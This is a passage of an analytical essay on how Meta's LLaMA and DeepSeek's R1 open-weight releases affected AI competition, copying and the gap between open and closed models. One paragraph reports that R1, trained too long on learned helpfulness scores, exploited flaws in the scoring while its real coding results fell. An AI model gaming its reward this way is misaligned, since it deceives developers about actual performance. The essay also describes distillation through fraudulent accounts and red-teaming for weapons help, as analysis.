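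The permission required the team to remove material clearly marked as stolen, to avoid publicly citing any LibGen data, and to red-team the models to see whether they would help with biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Theakanath warned that press coverage of the pirated books could weaken Meta's position with regulators.

This email is direct evidence that Meta relaxed its standards while believing that its competitors had already relaxed theirs, which is how people fear a race will damage safety. However, the standard it relaxed was respect for copyright, and the same email included a demand for more testing for dangerous capabilities. It could be a sign that Meta would cut corners elsewhere under enough pressure, but it contains no example of Meta dropping a safety test to save time.

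The exhibits are also a biased sample. The writers' lawyers were looking for evidence about books and had little reason to submit discussions of open weights or launch dates. If Meta's executives debated whether an open release would make OpenAI move faster, the exhibits are unlikely to include it.

### Meta's changes of course

Zuckerberg became more cautious a year after his open letter. In a July 2025 post about his plans for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, he wrote that the risks might require Meta to choose which models to release. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, read this as a sign that the company might scale back its open releases.

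In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark and kept its weights secret. Khaleej Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) describes the model as a departure from Llama, which had fallen behind the rest of the industry. In August Meta released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. On October 12 Meta presented two closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, which it compared with the best versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Three days later it released Muse Spark Open, a downloadable model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time.

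Meta gave the open version extra safety training because outsiders can modify it and run it on their own. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark Open model* (2026), the company also said the model had passed release criteria from its internal risk-management framework. Meta had offered no comparable public test when it released the first LLaMA.

Meta may have turned towards closed models for safety, the reason Zuckerberg gave in 2025, or for business reasons. Llama had lost ground, and Khaleej Times reports that Zuckerberg had been pushing Meta to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models. Either motive would have led to the same decision in April 2026, so the decision alone isn't evidence for one over the other.

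The October releases are easier to explain. The Indian Express linked Muse Spark Open to China's growing strength in open-weight models, and noted that three Chinese models beat it on a test of coding agents. Meta was behind again, this time among open developers, and it released an open-weight model. It did not release the weights of Wonder, which it considered competitive with the best models. Mladenovic and colleagues' model predicts this pattern.

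It also fits poorly with Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that giving away one model surrenders little advantage, which would have given Meta no competitive reason to hold back Wonder. Either he had changed his mind about how much a release helps competitors, or safety now mattered more. In either case, Meta adjusted its policy on openness to its circumstances.

### Why DeepSeek publishes

Before R1 made him famous, Liang had given only two press interviews about DeepSeek, both to the Chinese outlet Waves, as Reuters noted in Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. In the first, 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (May 2023), he explained that High-Flyer, his investment fund, had set up DeepSeek as a new company because its language models had no direct connection with finance. He discussed openness much more in the second, in July 2024.

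When the interviewer asked how DeepSeek could protect itself if it published its inventions, Liang replied, in the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, that secrecy protects a company only temporarily and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that knew how to invent the next thing. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He said that researchers enjoy seeing others build on their work, and that publishing earns a company respect and makes people want to join it.

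Liang thought DeepSeek lost little through open source and publishing, but translations differ on whether he thought it lost anything. In ChinaTalk's version, he says they "do not cost us anything". In the version in Fortune (2025), he says they do not lead to significant losses, which leaves room for some loss.

Liang also wanted China to start contributing its own inventions after thirty years of using other countries'. He said the real gap between Chinese and American AI was between imitation and originality, and that China would remain a follower unless someone closed it. He credited the lead of Nvidia, the American chip designer, to a whole Western community of engineers and companies. Chinese chipmakers struggled, in his view, partly because they had no such community and learned everything second-hand. He wanted to build one in China, and he promised that DeepSeek would not become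 closed because he thought a strong technical ecosystem mattered more.

Liang wanted to bring China closer to the frontier and saw publishing as part of how to do it. He spoke of joining a global wave of innovation, not of beating the United States. His stated goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can. A government might treat the same work as part of a national contest, but the interview is not evidence that Liang did.

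Liang's motives may have become more commercial since then. In July 2026, a purported record of a four-hour meeting between him and investors circulated. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that Bloomberg had not verified the document, so it deserves less weight than the interviews. In the excerpts translated by The Lowdown (2026), Liang says that DeepSeek has to survive as a company and could support itself by selling access to its models if technical progress stopped. Fan and Li separately reported that he had promised investors that DeepSeek would continue developing open models.

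A company can give away a model's weights and still charge for access to the model. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that DeepSeek has released every model since R1 under the MIT licence, so it earns nothing when a business runs one on its own machines. But many customers would rather pay DeepSeek to run the model for them. In a February 2025 analysis, DeepSeek estimated that R1 took in about $562,000 on an average day.

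### What DeepSeek could foresee

By the time it released R1, DeepSeek knew that it could disrupt its competitors. In May 2024 it had priced its V2 model at one yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent soon cut their prices. Liang told Waves that DeepSeek had disrupted the market by accident. He said it had added a small margin to its costs and had not expected anyone to be so sensitive to price.

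His surprise in 2024 is believable, but a strong reaction in 2025 could not have surprised him as much. The comparison is limited because the price war involved Chinese companies responding to a cheap service rather than to free weights. DeepSeek learned from it that rivals were watching, but not how American investors or governments would behave.

DeepSeek also expected others to build on R1, since it invited them to distill the model and sell the results. Liang knew that publishing detailed instructions would save them work. He said in the 2024 interview that technology has no real secrets but that copying it takes time and money.

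Liang and Zuckerberg thus defended openness on a similar premise, that secrecy only delays competitors. A temporary advantage may not be worth much to a company choosing a business strategy. In Bostrom's argument, however, the delay matters because the leader can use the time to work on safety. A developer could accept that rivals will catch up within a year and still think the year valuable. Liang's remarks show no sign that he weighed publishing in this way.

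The available material suggests that he thought little about such dangers in general. ChinaTalk noted in its introduction to the 2024 interview that DeepSeek's mission statement did not mention safety, and found that the dangers of AGI never came up in the leaked investor meeting. Investors may not have asked about them. The R1 paper warns about fine-tuning, so DeepSeek's researchers had at least considered misuse.

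ChinaTalk also thought that Liang did not sound like someone racing against time, and noted that a follower benefits from a long race. But in The Lowdown's excerpts from the same transcript, he says that each DeepSeek model should first of all help the company build the next one, because this is the fastest route to AGI. Liang may care little about overtaking a particular rival but still want to reach AGI soon.

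### What each could have done instead

Hawley and Blumenthal named two other ways Meta could have given researchers access to LLaMA. Meta could have let them send questions to the model over the internet through an API, or let them run it in a restricted environment on Meta's own computers. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already kept their newest models behind interfaces of this kind, so Meta did not need to invent a new method.

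These options would have made a leak much less likely, but they would also have made LLaMA less useful to science, because researchers need the weights to study a model's internal workings or retrain it. The senators conceded that access to the full model allows research that closed systems do not. Meta could still have given the weights to a smaller group and offered everyone else an API.

Meta's simplest alternative to releasing Llama 2 was to keep the weights private. The original LLaMA files would have continued to circulate, but without permission for commercial use, so companies that took legal advice would have hesitated to build products on them.

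DeepSeek had even more choices, because it could release or withhold each part of R1 separately. The company already ran a preview as a web service and could have continued to sell access. It could have published the weights without explaining the training method, or described the method and kept the weights. It could also have forbidden competitors to train on R1's answers, although such a ban is hard to enforce. DeepSeek instead published both the weights and the method and allowed others to train on R1's answers, but it withheld the training data.

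DeepSeek could also have delayed releasing R1's weights, as Meta later did with Muse Spark. Meta offered that model as a closed product in April 2026 and released an open version about six months later, after additional safety training. If DeepSeek had done the same, competitors would have known what R1 could do, but they would have had to work out the method themselves or wait. DeepSeek would have lost some of the recognition that Liang valued, and the delay would have held back the Chinese developers he hoped to help.

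## What other developers took from the released models

Developers who download a released model can continue training its weights, or copy its design (the arrangement and sizes of its parts) and train new weights from scratch. They can also distill the model by collecting its answers and training another model on them. If the original developer has published the training method, others can follow it.

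Much of this borrowing leaves a public record. A downloadable model comes with a configuration file, which lists details such as the number of layers, and usually with a model card, where the developer describes the model and often names the one it started from. Papers also credit earlier work. These records are fairly good evidence of which open developers built on whose work. Outsiders can rarely tell what closed developers borrowed, because those developers publish very few such records.

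### Chatbots built on LLaMA

LLaMA could continue a piece of text but had not been trained to follow instructions, so it made a poor chatbot. On 13 March 2023, ten days after the leak, a group at Stanford University published a cheap way to fix this. The group gave an OpenAI model a small set of tasks written by people and had it generate 52,000 similar instructions with answers. It then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on this data and called the result Alpaca. Generating the data cost less than $500. The fine-tuning took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100. In the group's own blind comparison, Alpaca won about as often as the OpenAI model that had generated its training data.

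Alpaca was cheap because Meta and OpenAI had already done the expensive work. Touvron and colleagues estimated that training the largest LLaMA needed 2,048 graphics processors for about 21 days, or roughly a million processor-hours. The smallest version took far less, but still much more than a university group would normally use for one experiment.

At the end of March, researchers from Berkeley and other universities released Vicuna, a version of the 13B LLaMA fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. The training cost roughly $300. Using GPT-4 to grade the answers, the researchers reported that Vicuna reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but they acknowledged that the test was not rigorous.

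Georgi Gerganov had meanwhile written llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. It stores each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the memory the 7B model needs from 14 gigabytes to roughly 4 and makes its answers only slightly worse. Universities could apply to Meta for the weights, so Alpaca might well have appeared without the leak. The leak probably mattered more for llama.cpp, since many of its hobbyist users would not have qualified for access.

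These projects looked more impressive than they were. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models on ChatGPT's answers for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), and people initially rated the models highly. More careful tests showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's confident style but little of its knowledge, and had hardly improved on tasks their training examples did not cover. The researchers concluded that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation. LLaMA therefore let small teams build a convincing chatbot within weeks, but they could not match GPT-4 this way.

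### What LLaMA itself had borrowed

LLaMA's design contained few new ideas. Touvron and colleagues credited each of its main departures from the standard design to an earlier model. A step that keeps training stable came from OpenAI's GPT-3, a mathematical function inside each layer from Google's PaLM, and the method of representing word order from GPTNeo, an earlier open model. The training data was public.

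The more distinctive choice was to train small models for a long time. DeepMind researchers had worked out how to get the best model from a fixed amount of training compute, and they recommended about 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion weights. Touvron and colleagues found that one with 7 billion weights was still improving after a trillion tokens. Training a small model for this long takes more compute than necessary to reach a given score, but the finished model takes less compute to run, which is also why LLaMA suited people with a single graphics processor or a laptop.

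Most people could not have obtained weights like LLaMA's elsewhere, because few had the million processor-hours needed to train such a model. The release was therefore valuable to those who downloaded it. But another well-funded laboratory could have built a similar model from the published literature, which weakens the claim that only Meta could have supplied one.

### Chinese models built on Llama

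*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) says that many Chinese laboratories first built their models on Llama and its architecture. A laboratory that continues training Llama's weights benefits directly from Meta's spending on computing, while one that copies only the architecture still has to pay for its own training run.

The dispute over Yi involved the difference between reusing a model's design and reusing its weights. In November 2023, developers noticed that Yi-34B, a model from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, had the same structure as Llama except for two renamed components. The company agreed to restore the usual names and said that it had trained the weights from scratch. The matching structure was consistent with this, since a configuration file describes a model's design and not where its weights came from. Meta had itself adopted much of the shared design from OpenAI,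 Google and others.

Copying Llama's design spared 01.AI some experiments and let programs written for Llama run Yi with little or no change. Zuckerberg hoped that outside developers would improve the tools around Llama, and they did, but those tools also helped Meta's competitors.

Chinese developers did not depend on Llama for long. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, overtook Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face. In the same month, 63% of the new fine-tuned or otherwise derived models on the site were built on Chinese models. Llama helped some Chinese laboratories start sooner, but how much sooner cannot be determined from records of which models were built on which. Alibaba and DeepSeek had the money and staff to train their own models, and they might have reached the same point somewhat later without Llama.

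### How DeepSeek turned V3 into R1

Other developers could copy more from R1 than from LLaMA because DeepSeek described a training method that OpenAI had kept secret. Its core was reinforcement learning with checked answers, which produced R1-Zero. The remaining steps made this awkward model usable.

Guo and colleagues went back to the base version of V3 and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable worked examples. They then repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language. They had this intermediate model answer many questions several times each and kept only the correct, readable solutions. This gave them about 600,000 reasoning examples, and they added about 200,000 more on writing, factual questions and other tasks.

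They used all 800,000 examples to fine-tune the base version of V3 afresh. A last round of reinforcement learning mixed checked answers with scores from other models that had learned to judge helpfulness and safety. The results in *DeepSeek-R1* show what each stage contributed:

| Stage | Training | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
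| Dev1 | Readable examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning again | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Final reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero was already almost as good at mathematics as the finished R1, so most of the later work went into making the model pleasant and useful. A competitor that only wanted a strong problem-solver could skip much of that later work.

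The team also published some failures. When it trained too long on the helpfulness scores, the model learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. Its scores kept rising while its results on programming problems fell. The team therefore used these scores only for the last 400 steps, and did not use trained models to score answers at all when training R1-Zero. Such warnings save other developers the expense of repeating these mistakes.

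DeepSeek used the 800,000 examples to distill R1 into six smaller models, from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. Four started from Qwen models and two from Llama models. This was Alpaca's approach with many more examples, which included full reasoning and not just short answers. Guo and colleagues report that the distilled models beat the versions that Alibaba and Meta had tuned to follow instructions. DeepSeek had built on Meta's weights, and it released the improved versions for anyone to use, including Meta.

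### What the published cost leaves out

DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000. Training R1-Zero took 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips 198 hours, or about 101,000 chip-hours. Creating the training examples for R1 took another 5,000 chip-hours, and training R1 itself took 41,000. The team multiplied the total of 147,000 chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

DeepSeek could not have built R1 from scratch for $294,000. That figure leaves out the training of V3's base version, without which there would have been no R1. ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* gives about $5.5 million for V3, almost nineteen times as much. The $294,000 also excludes trial runs on a smaller model with 30 billion weights, which gave the team the confidence to attempt the large one. It is only a rental price for chips, so it does not cover salaries.

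For a competitor, however, the smaller number may matter more. Anyone who downloads the base version of V3 avoids spending the $5.5 million, and the steps from there to R1 account for only about 5% of the combined sum. The competitor would still need hundreds of chips, capable engineers and a large collection of hard questions with checkable answers, since DeepSeek did not publish its own collection. It would also have to get the method to work, which proved harder than it looks in the paper.

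### Attempts to repeat and extend the work

The basic effect was easy to reproduce on a small scale. Within days of R1's release, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his colleagues published TinyZero. They trained small models to play Countdown by rewarding correct results. In the game, players combine given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to check and revise their attempts, and the computing cost less than $30. This confirmed that the method could work, but a number game is much easier than the problems R1 was built for.

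A larger attempt at first fell short of DeepSeek's results. DeepSeek had reported a score of 47% on AIME after also applying pure reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, applied the same basic algorithm to the same model and reached only 30%. They complained that DeepSeek's account left out important details. They reached 50% after making four changes of their own, which they published along with their code and data.

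Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, took more from V3 than from R1. According to ByteByteGo, Moonshot used V3's design as the starting point for Kimi K2, which it released about half a year later. It enlarged the model from 671 billion weights to a trillion but reduced the number used for each token from 37 billion to 32 billion. It kept DeepSeek's technique for compressing what the model stores about earlier words, which saves memory in long conversations. Training became unstable at the larger size, so Moonshot developed and published a new training algorithm. Zhipu AI, a third Chinese company, later adopted a technique from a newer DeepSeek model for its GLM-5.

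ByteByteGo is a newsletter that relies on the companies' public descriptions, so it is weaker evidence than the papers. A shared design doesn't always mean one company copied another. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that Mistral had released a mixture-of-experts model before V3, although they consider DeepSeek's version particularly effective. Moonshot's borrowing is clearer because it copied a specific combination of design choices.

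Moonshot's Kimi K2 is probably the best example of a release narrowing the gap between competitors. Moonshot did not have to repeat DeepSeek's experiments, so it could use its limited computing for a larger model and a new algorithm. But Moonshot was also a follower, and its progress does not show that the leading American companies moved any faster.

### What open developers took from closed ones

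DeepSeek was itself following OpenAI, which had previewed o1 in September 2024 and shown that training a model to reason at length was worthwhile. Alibaba, another Chinese company, released a preview of its open reasoning model, QwQ-32B, before R1 came out. On the AIME math test, R1 scored 79.8% against 79.2% for o1. But it was well behind o1 on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, with 30.1% against 47.0%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

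American companies say that DeepSeek took much more than an idea. OpenAI accused it of distillation in 2025, after R1's success, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to a congressional committee on China. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others of trying to "free-ride" on its investments. But OpenAI had not published a detailed account to support its claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*.

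Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave more detail later that month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It acknowledged that distilling one's own models is normal, but objected to rivals using the method in breach of its terms.

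The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data* lists more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude for DeepSeek, compared with 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. Even 150,000 exchanges could be useful, since Alpaca was trained on only 52,000 examples. Anthropic based its attribution on IP addresses, account data, patterns of use and information from other companies. Its figures are specific enough to take seriously, but outsiders cannot check most of this evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and has argued for restricting China's access to chips.

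Anthropic made larger accusations against Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek in September 2026 (Exame, *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização*, 2026). The American government had already accused Moonshot of distilling Claude to build its newer Kimi K3 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026).

Independent evidence on whether Kimi K3 was trained by distillation is mixed. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that the model called itself Claude in a notable share of its answers. This fits distillation, but a model could also pick up the habit from copies of Claude's answers on the web. Researchers quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s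 Kimi K3* (2026) said that evidence of distillation was lacking, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. China's commerce ministry says accusations of large-scale distillation have no factual or legal basis, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*.

DeepSeek says that text from OpenAI's models entered the training data of V3, R1's base model, only through ordinary web pages. R1-Zero's training partly supports this claim, since it rewarded correct answers and did not need anyone else's solutions. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, so there was little of it to copy. However, Guo and colleagues think reinforcement learning worked because the base model could already produce plausible solutions, which it had learned from mathematics and code on the web. Some of that material may have come from closed models, so R1 could have benefited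 from OpenAI's models even if DeepSeek never set out to distill them.

These accusations matter for the argument about open releases because they describe another way for followers to catch up. If Meta and DeepSeek had kept their weights private, Chinese developers could still have collected answers from Claude and ChatGPT. But Gudibande and colleagues found that distillation works better with a good base model, and open releases supplied such models to anyone who could not build one. The releases therefore don't account for all of the followers' progress, though distillation alone might not have taken them as far.

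### Who could improve on the models

Most people who download weights cannot build a better model from them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls that he and others objected to OpenAI's early plan to be open because they expected advanced AI to consist of algorithms that could leak and make anyone with a copy a leading laboratory. Computing power turned out to matter far more than they had assumed, so people who have an open-weight model today "can use it but not improve upon it".

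Most users of the released models are not competing in the AI race, so the number of derived models on Hugging Face is limited evidence of how many developers have joined it. Most of these derived models adapt an existing model to a particular language or task. For example, a law office might fine-tune Qwen on contracts to make a useful tool for its own work.

But Alexander's remark is too strong if taken literally. Yu and colleagues improved on DeepSeek's training method, and Moonshot built a larger model from DeepSeek's design. Both groups had chips and experienced researchers. Openness therefore brought a few well-equipped followers closer to the frontier and mainly gave everyone else cheaper access to AI.

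There is much less evidence that the leading companies learned from the released models. OpenAI already had o1 and had announced its successor, o3, a month before R1's release. Google had released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024. Neither company needed DeepSeek's work to learn that reinforcement learning could produce a reasoning model. They could still have learned how to train or run their models more cheaply, but they would have had no reason to announce it.

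Even if there were proof that a leading developer had borrowed a technique from DeepSeek, it would not show whether the developer built its next model any sooner. The developer might otherwise have found the same technique on its own a few weeks later, or it might have used the savings to lower its prices.

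## How the gap between open and closed models changed, and whether the frontier sped up

The record of who built on whose model shows that released weights and methods helped some followers, but we need dates and test scores to tell how far behind the followers were and whether the leading companies moved any faster. Most of the scores come from benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that many models attempt.

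### How to measure a lag

Open models' lag behind closed ones is the time between when a closed model first reached a given level of capability and when an open-weight model did.

Much of the data comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model, using Epoch's own tests and results from developers and benchmark creators. A statistical model fits the results together, so Epoch can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

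The measured lag depends heavily on the chosen level, as R1 shows. In Epoch's July 2026 table, R1 scores 139.7 and is the first open model to beat o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model that scores 136.6. OpenAI had released o1-mini on 12 September 2024, 130 days before R1.

The lag is much shorter when measured at R1's own score of 139.7. The first closed model to reach that level was the full o1, which scored 142.7 and was released by OpenAI on 17 December 2024, five weeks before R1. But R1 did not match o1 on the index. No open model did until Alibaba released a new version of Qwen3 in July 2025, so the lag at o1's level was seven months.

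The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's intervals overlap, running from 137.6 to 144.4 for R1 and from 140.1 to 147.9 for o1, so an analyst might treat the models as tied and conclude that DeepSeek caught up with o1 in five weeks.

### Epoch's averages

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. For each score that both open and closed models had reached, Epoch measured the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one, then averaged those gaps.

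For example, for scores between DeepSeek-V3's 133.0 and o1-mini's 136.6, the gap is 130 days, the time from o1-mini's release to R1's. For scores between o1-mini's and R1's, it is 34 days, the time from o1's release to R1's. The average gap for scores from V3's to R1's is about 85 days. Epoch's actual calculation also counted an open model as having caught up when the difference in scores was not statistically significant.

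In May 2026, Epoch AI used a different method and found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May. For each day, it took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the closed record was not significantly better, meaning that the open model won in at least 5% of many resampled versions of the data. The lag therefore grew by a day for every day without a better open model. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months.

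The change from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap grew. One figure averages over scores and the other over days, and four months is well inside the confidence interval of the first estimate. The estimates also cover periods of very different lengths.

The gap varied widely around the three-month average. Epoch counted DeepSeek-V2 as the model that caught up with GPT-4, about 14 months after GPT-4's release. It rated Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, which was then only a month old. Meta had thus almost closed the gap half a year before R1, but o1-mini opened it again.

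### The gap after R1

The July 2026 table also makes it possible to compare the best open and closed scores on particular dates:

| Date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek-V3, 133.0 | 9.7 |
| 20 January 2025 | o1, 142.7 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 3.0 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, 150.0 | Qwen3-235B (July version), 145.0 | 5.0 |
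| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.7 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.6 | 8.1 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 | Kimi K2.6, 151.4 | 9.9 |
| 16 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 | GLM-5.2, 152.7 | 8.6 |

R1 cut the gap by more than two thirds in a day, but open developers did not keep it that small. Epoch's daily figures for the gap averaged 8 points over the first five months of 2026, much more than on the day R1 came out and about the same as just before it. The average is more useful than the figure for a single day because one release can change the gap considerably. The gap was 6.5 points when Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it grew to 9.9 three days later when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro.

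All the open models in the table are Chinese, so the gap is also a rough measure of the distance between China and the United States. Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 in May 2026, only slightly more than Zhipu AI's open GLM-5.2. R1 briefly brought China close to the American frontier, and Chinese developers have improved a great deal since then but have not caught up.

### Tests that give other answers

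Epoch warned that its estimates may make the gap look too small, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret. Developers of open models may be more inclined to tune them to public tests. The estimates could also make the gap look too large, because testers often rent open models from outside hosts, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings on the subject, reports longer lags for some skills. In October 2026, Epoch put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. Open models were also about seven months behind on questions about assembling IKEA furniture, which test visual and spatial reasoning. A general index can therefore understate the delay that matters for a particular danger, such as hacking.

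WeirdML tests how well models write code for unusual machine learning problems. It has 19 tasks, and a model's score for each run is the best of five attempts. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a post by the benchmark's makers, open developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4 on these tasks. R1 was the first strong open reasoning model, but it did not reach the level of OpenAI's o1 models. Eleven months after the o1 preview, no open model had reached that level on WeirdML, not even Qwen3, which had overtaken o1 on Epoch's index. The post concluded that the gap was not shrinking, but only tentatively, because it had so little data.

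In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reached the conclusion that differs most from the others. They work at SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and AI. They argued that every benchmark suits a particular period and stops being useful once models score near the top, so they divided the history of language models into three eras and chose new tests for each.

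Cloutier and colleagues concluded that the time open models take to catch up with closed ones halves with each era. In the first era, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a combined score of 75.7 and Llama 2 a score of 39.9, and Meta did not close that gap until Llama 3.1 405B. In the second, which began with the preview of o1, DeepSeek took 8.5 months to catch up, with an updated R1 in May 2025. In the third, the era of agents that carry out long tasks with a computer, Moonshot overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months.

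Three eras are too few to establish a pattern, and this one depends on which closed model the gap is measured from. On Epoch's index, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.6, below the 153.4 of Google's slightly older Gemini 3 Pro. Cloutier and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 also did better than Opus 4.5 on their tests, and that open developers took six months to pass GPT-5.2. A fall from 8.5 months to six is much less than a halving. They also still preferred Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat it on their benchmarks.

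One advantage of their method is that it measures how soon others can copy a new kind of model, which matters if a company hopes to keep a breakthrough to itself. Epoch's daily average also reflects ordinary improvements to existing models. So followers could be copying each breakthrough faster while the general gap stays the same, because the leaders produce the next one sooner.

Competitors have moved closer together on LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) studied the site's ratings between July 2024 and September 2026 in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*. The gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, so the convergence was not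 just the result of the same companies releasing more models. A 100-point lead on this kind of scale usually means winning about 64% of comparisons.

Raman and colleagues also found that developers improved most where they were weakest. If a developer was ten points further behind in a category, its next model tended to gain almost five more points there. This fits the idea that followers learn from leaders, but the finding covers closed followers as well as open ones, and the researchers make no claim about what caused the convergence. Votes may also understate differences in ability, because two models can answer an easy question equally well even if one is much better at hard problems.

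### What the lag leaves out

The open-closed gap depends partly on which developers release their weights, so it differs slightly from the gap between competitors. If DeepSeek had built R1 but kept the weights private, V3 would have been the best open model in January 2025, and the measured gap would have stayed at 9.7 points even though OpenAI still had a rival 3 points behind.

R1's release could shorten OpenAI's lead in reasoning models only by helping other developers catch up, and the dates suggest that some would soon have done so anyway. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 141.8, five weeks after R1, hardly enough time to develop a model from scratch. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o1's record on 25 March 2025.

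Release dates can also make a leader's advantage look smaller than it is. Cloutier and colleagues say that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model, so measuring OpenAI's lead from the release date leaves out about seven months. Epoch adds that closed developers do not always release their best models. A company may hold a model back to test its safety.

These hidden leads matter for Bostrom's argument, in which a leader uses its extra time for safety work. The argument depends on how long a developer believes it can wait before a rival overtakes it. Public scores can influence that belief, but the developer also knows what it has not released and has to guess what its rivals are holding back.

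### Whether DeepSeek was ahead of the trend

V3 was about as capable as one would have expected from earlier open models. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024, scores 122.5 on Epoch's index. V3, released eight months later, scores 133.0, a rise of about 15 points a year. The best closed models improved at much the same rate, as the next part of this section shows.

R1 was a bigger jump, adding 6.7 points to V3's score in 25 days. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini had already made a similar jump in September 2024, when it beat the previous closed record by 6.6 points. DeepSeek repeated this about four months later, which is close to Epoch's average lag of 3.5 months. So R1 was above the trend in open models' scores but about as late as open models usually were. The average lag is uncertain and includes R1, so it can show only that R1's lag was not exceptional.

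DeepSeek stands out more for how little computing it used. Epoch estimates that training V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about an eleventh of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B. V3 nevertheless scores higher in the October 2025 edition of the index, at 132.3 to Llama's 128.0.

That comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because Meta's model used an unusual amount of computing for its score. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released in June 2024 and trained with 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, scores 125.5. Six months later, V3 scored almost 7 points more with slightly more computing. This is rapid progress, but some of it came from methods that improved across the industry, and the index can't separate that part from DeepSeek's own inventions.

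### Whether the frontier sped up

No open-weight model held the record on Epoch's index between March 2023 and June 2026, so measuring the frontier's speed requires only the closed models.

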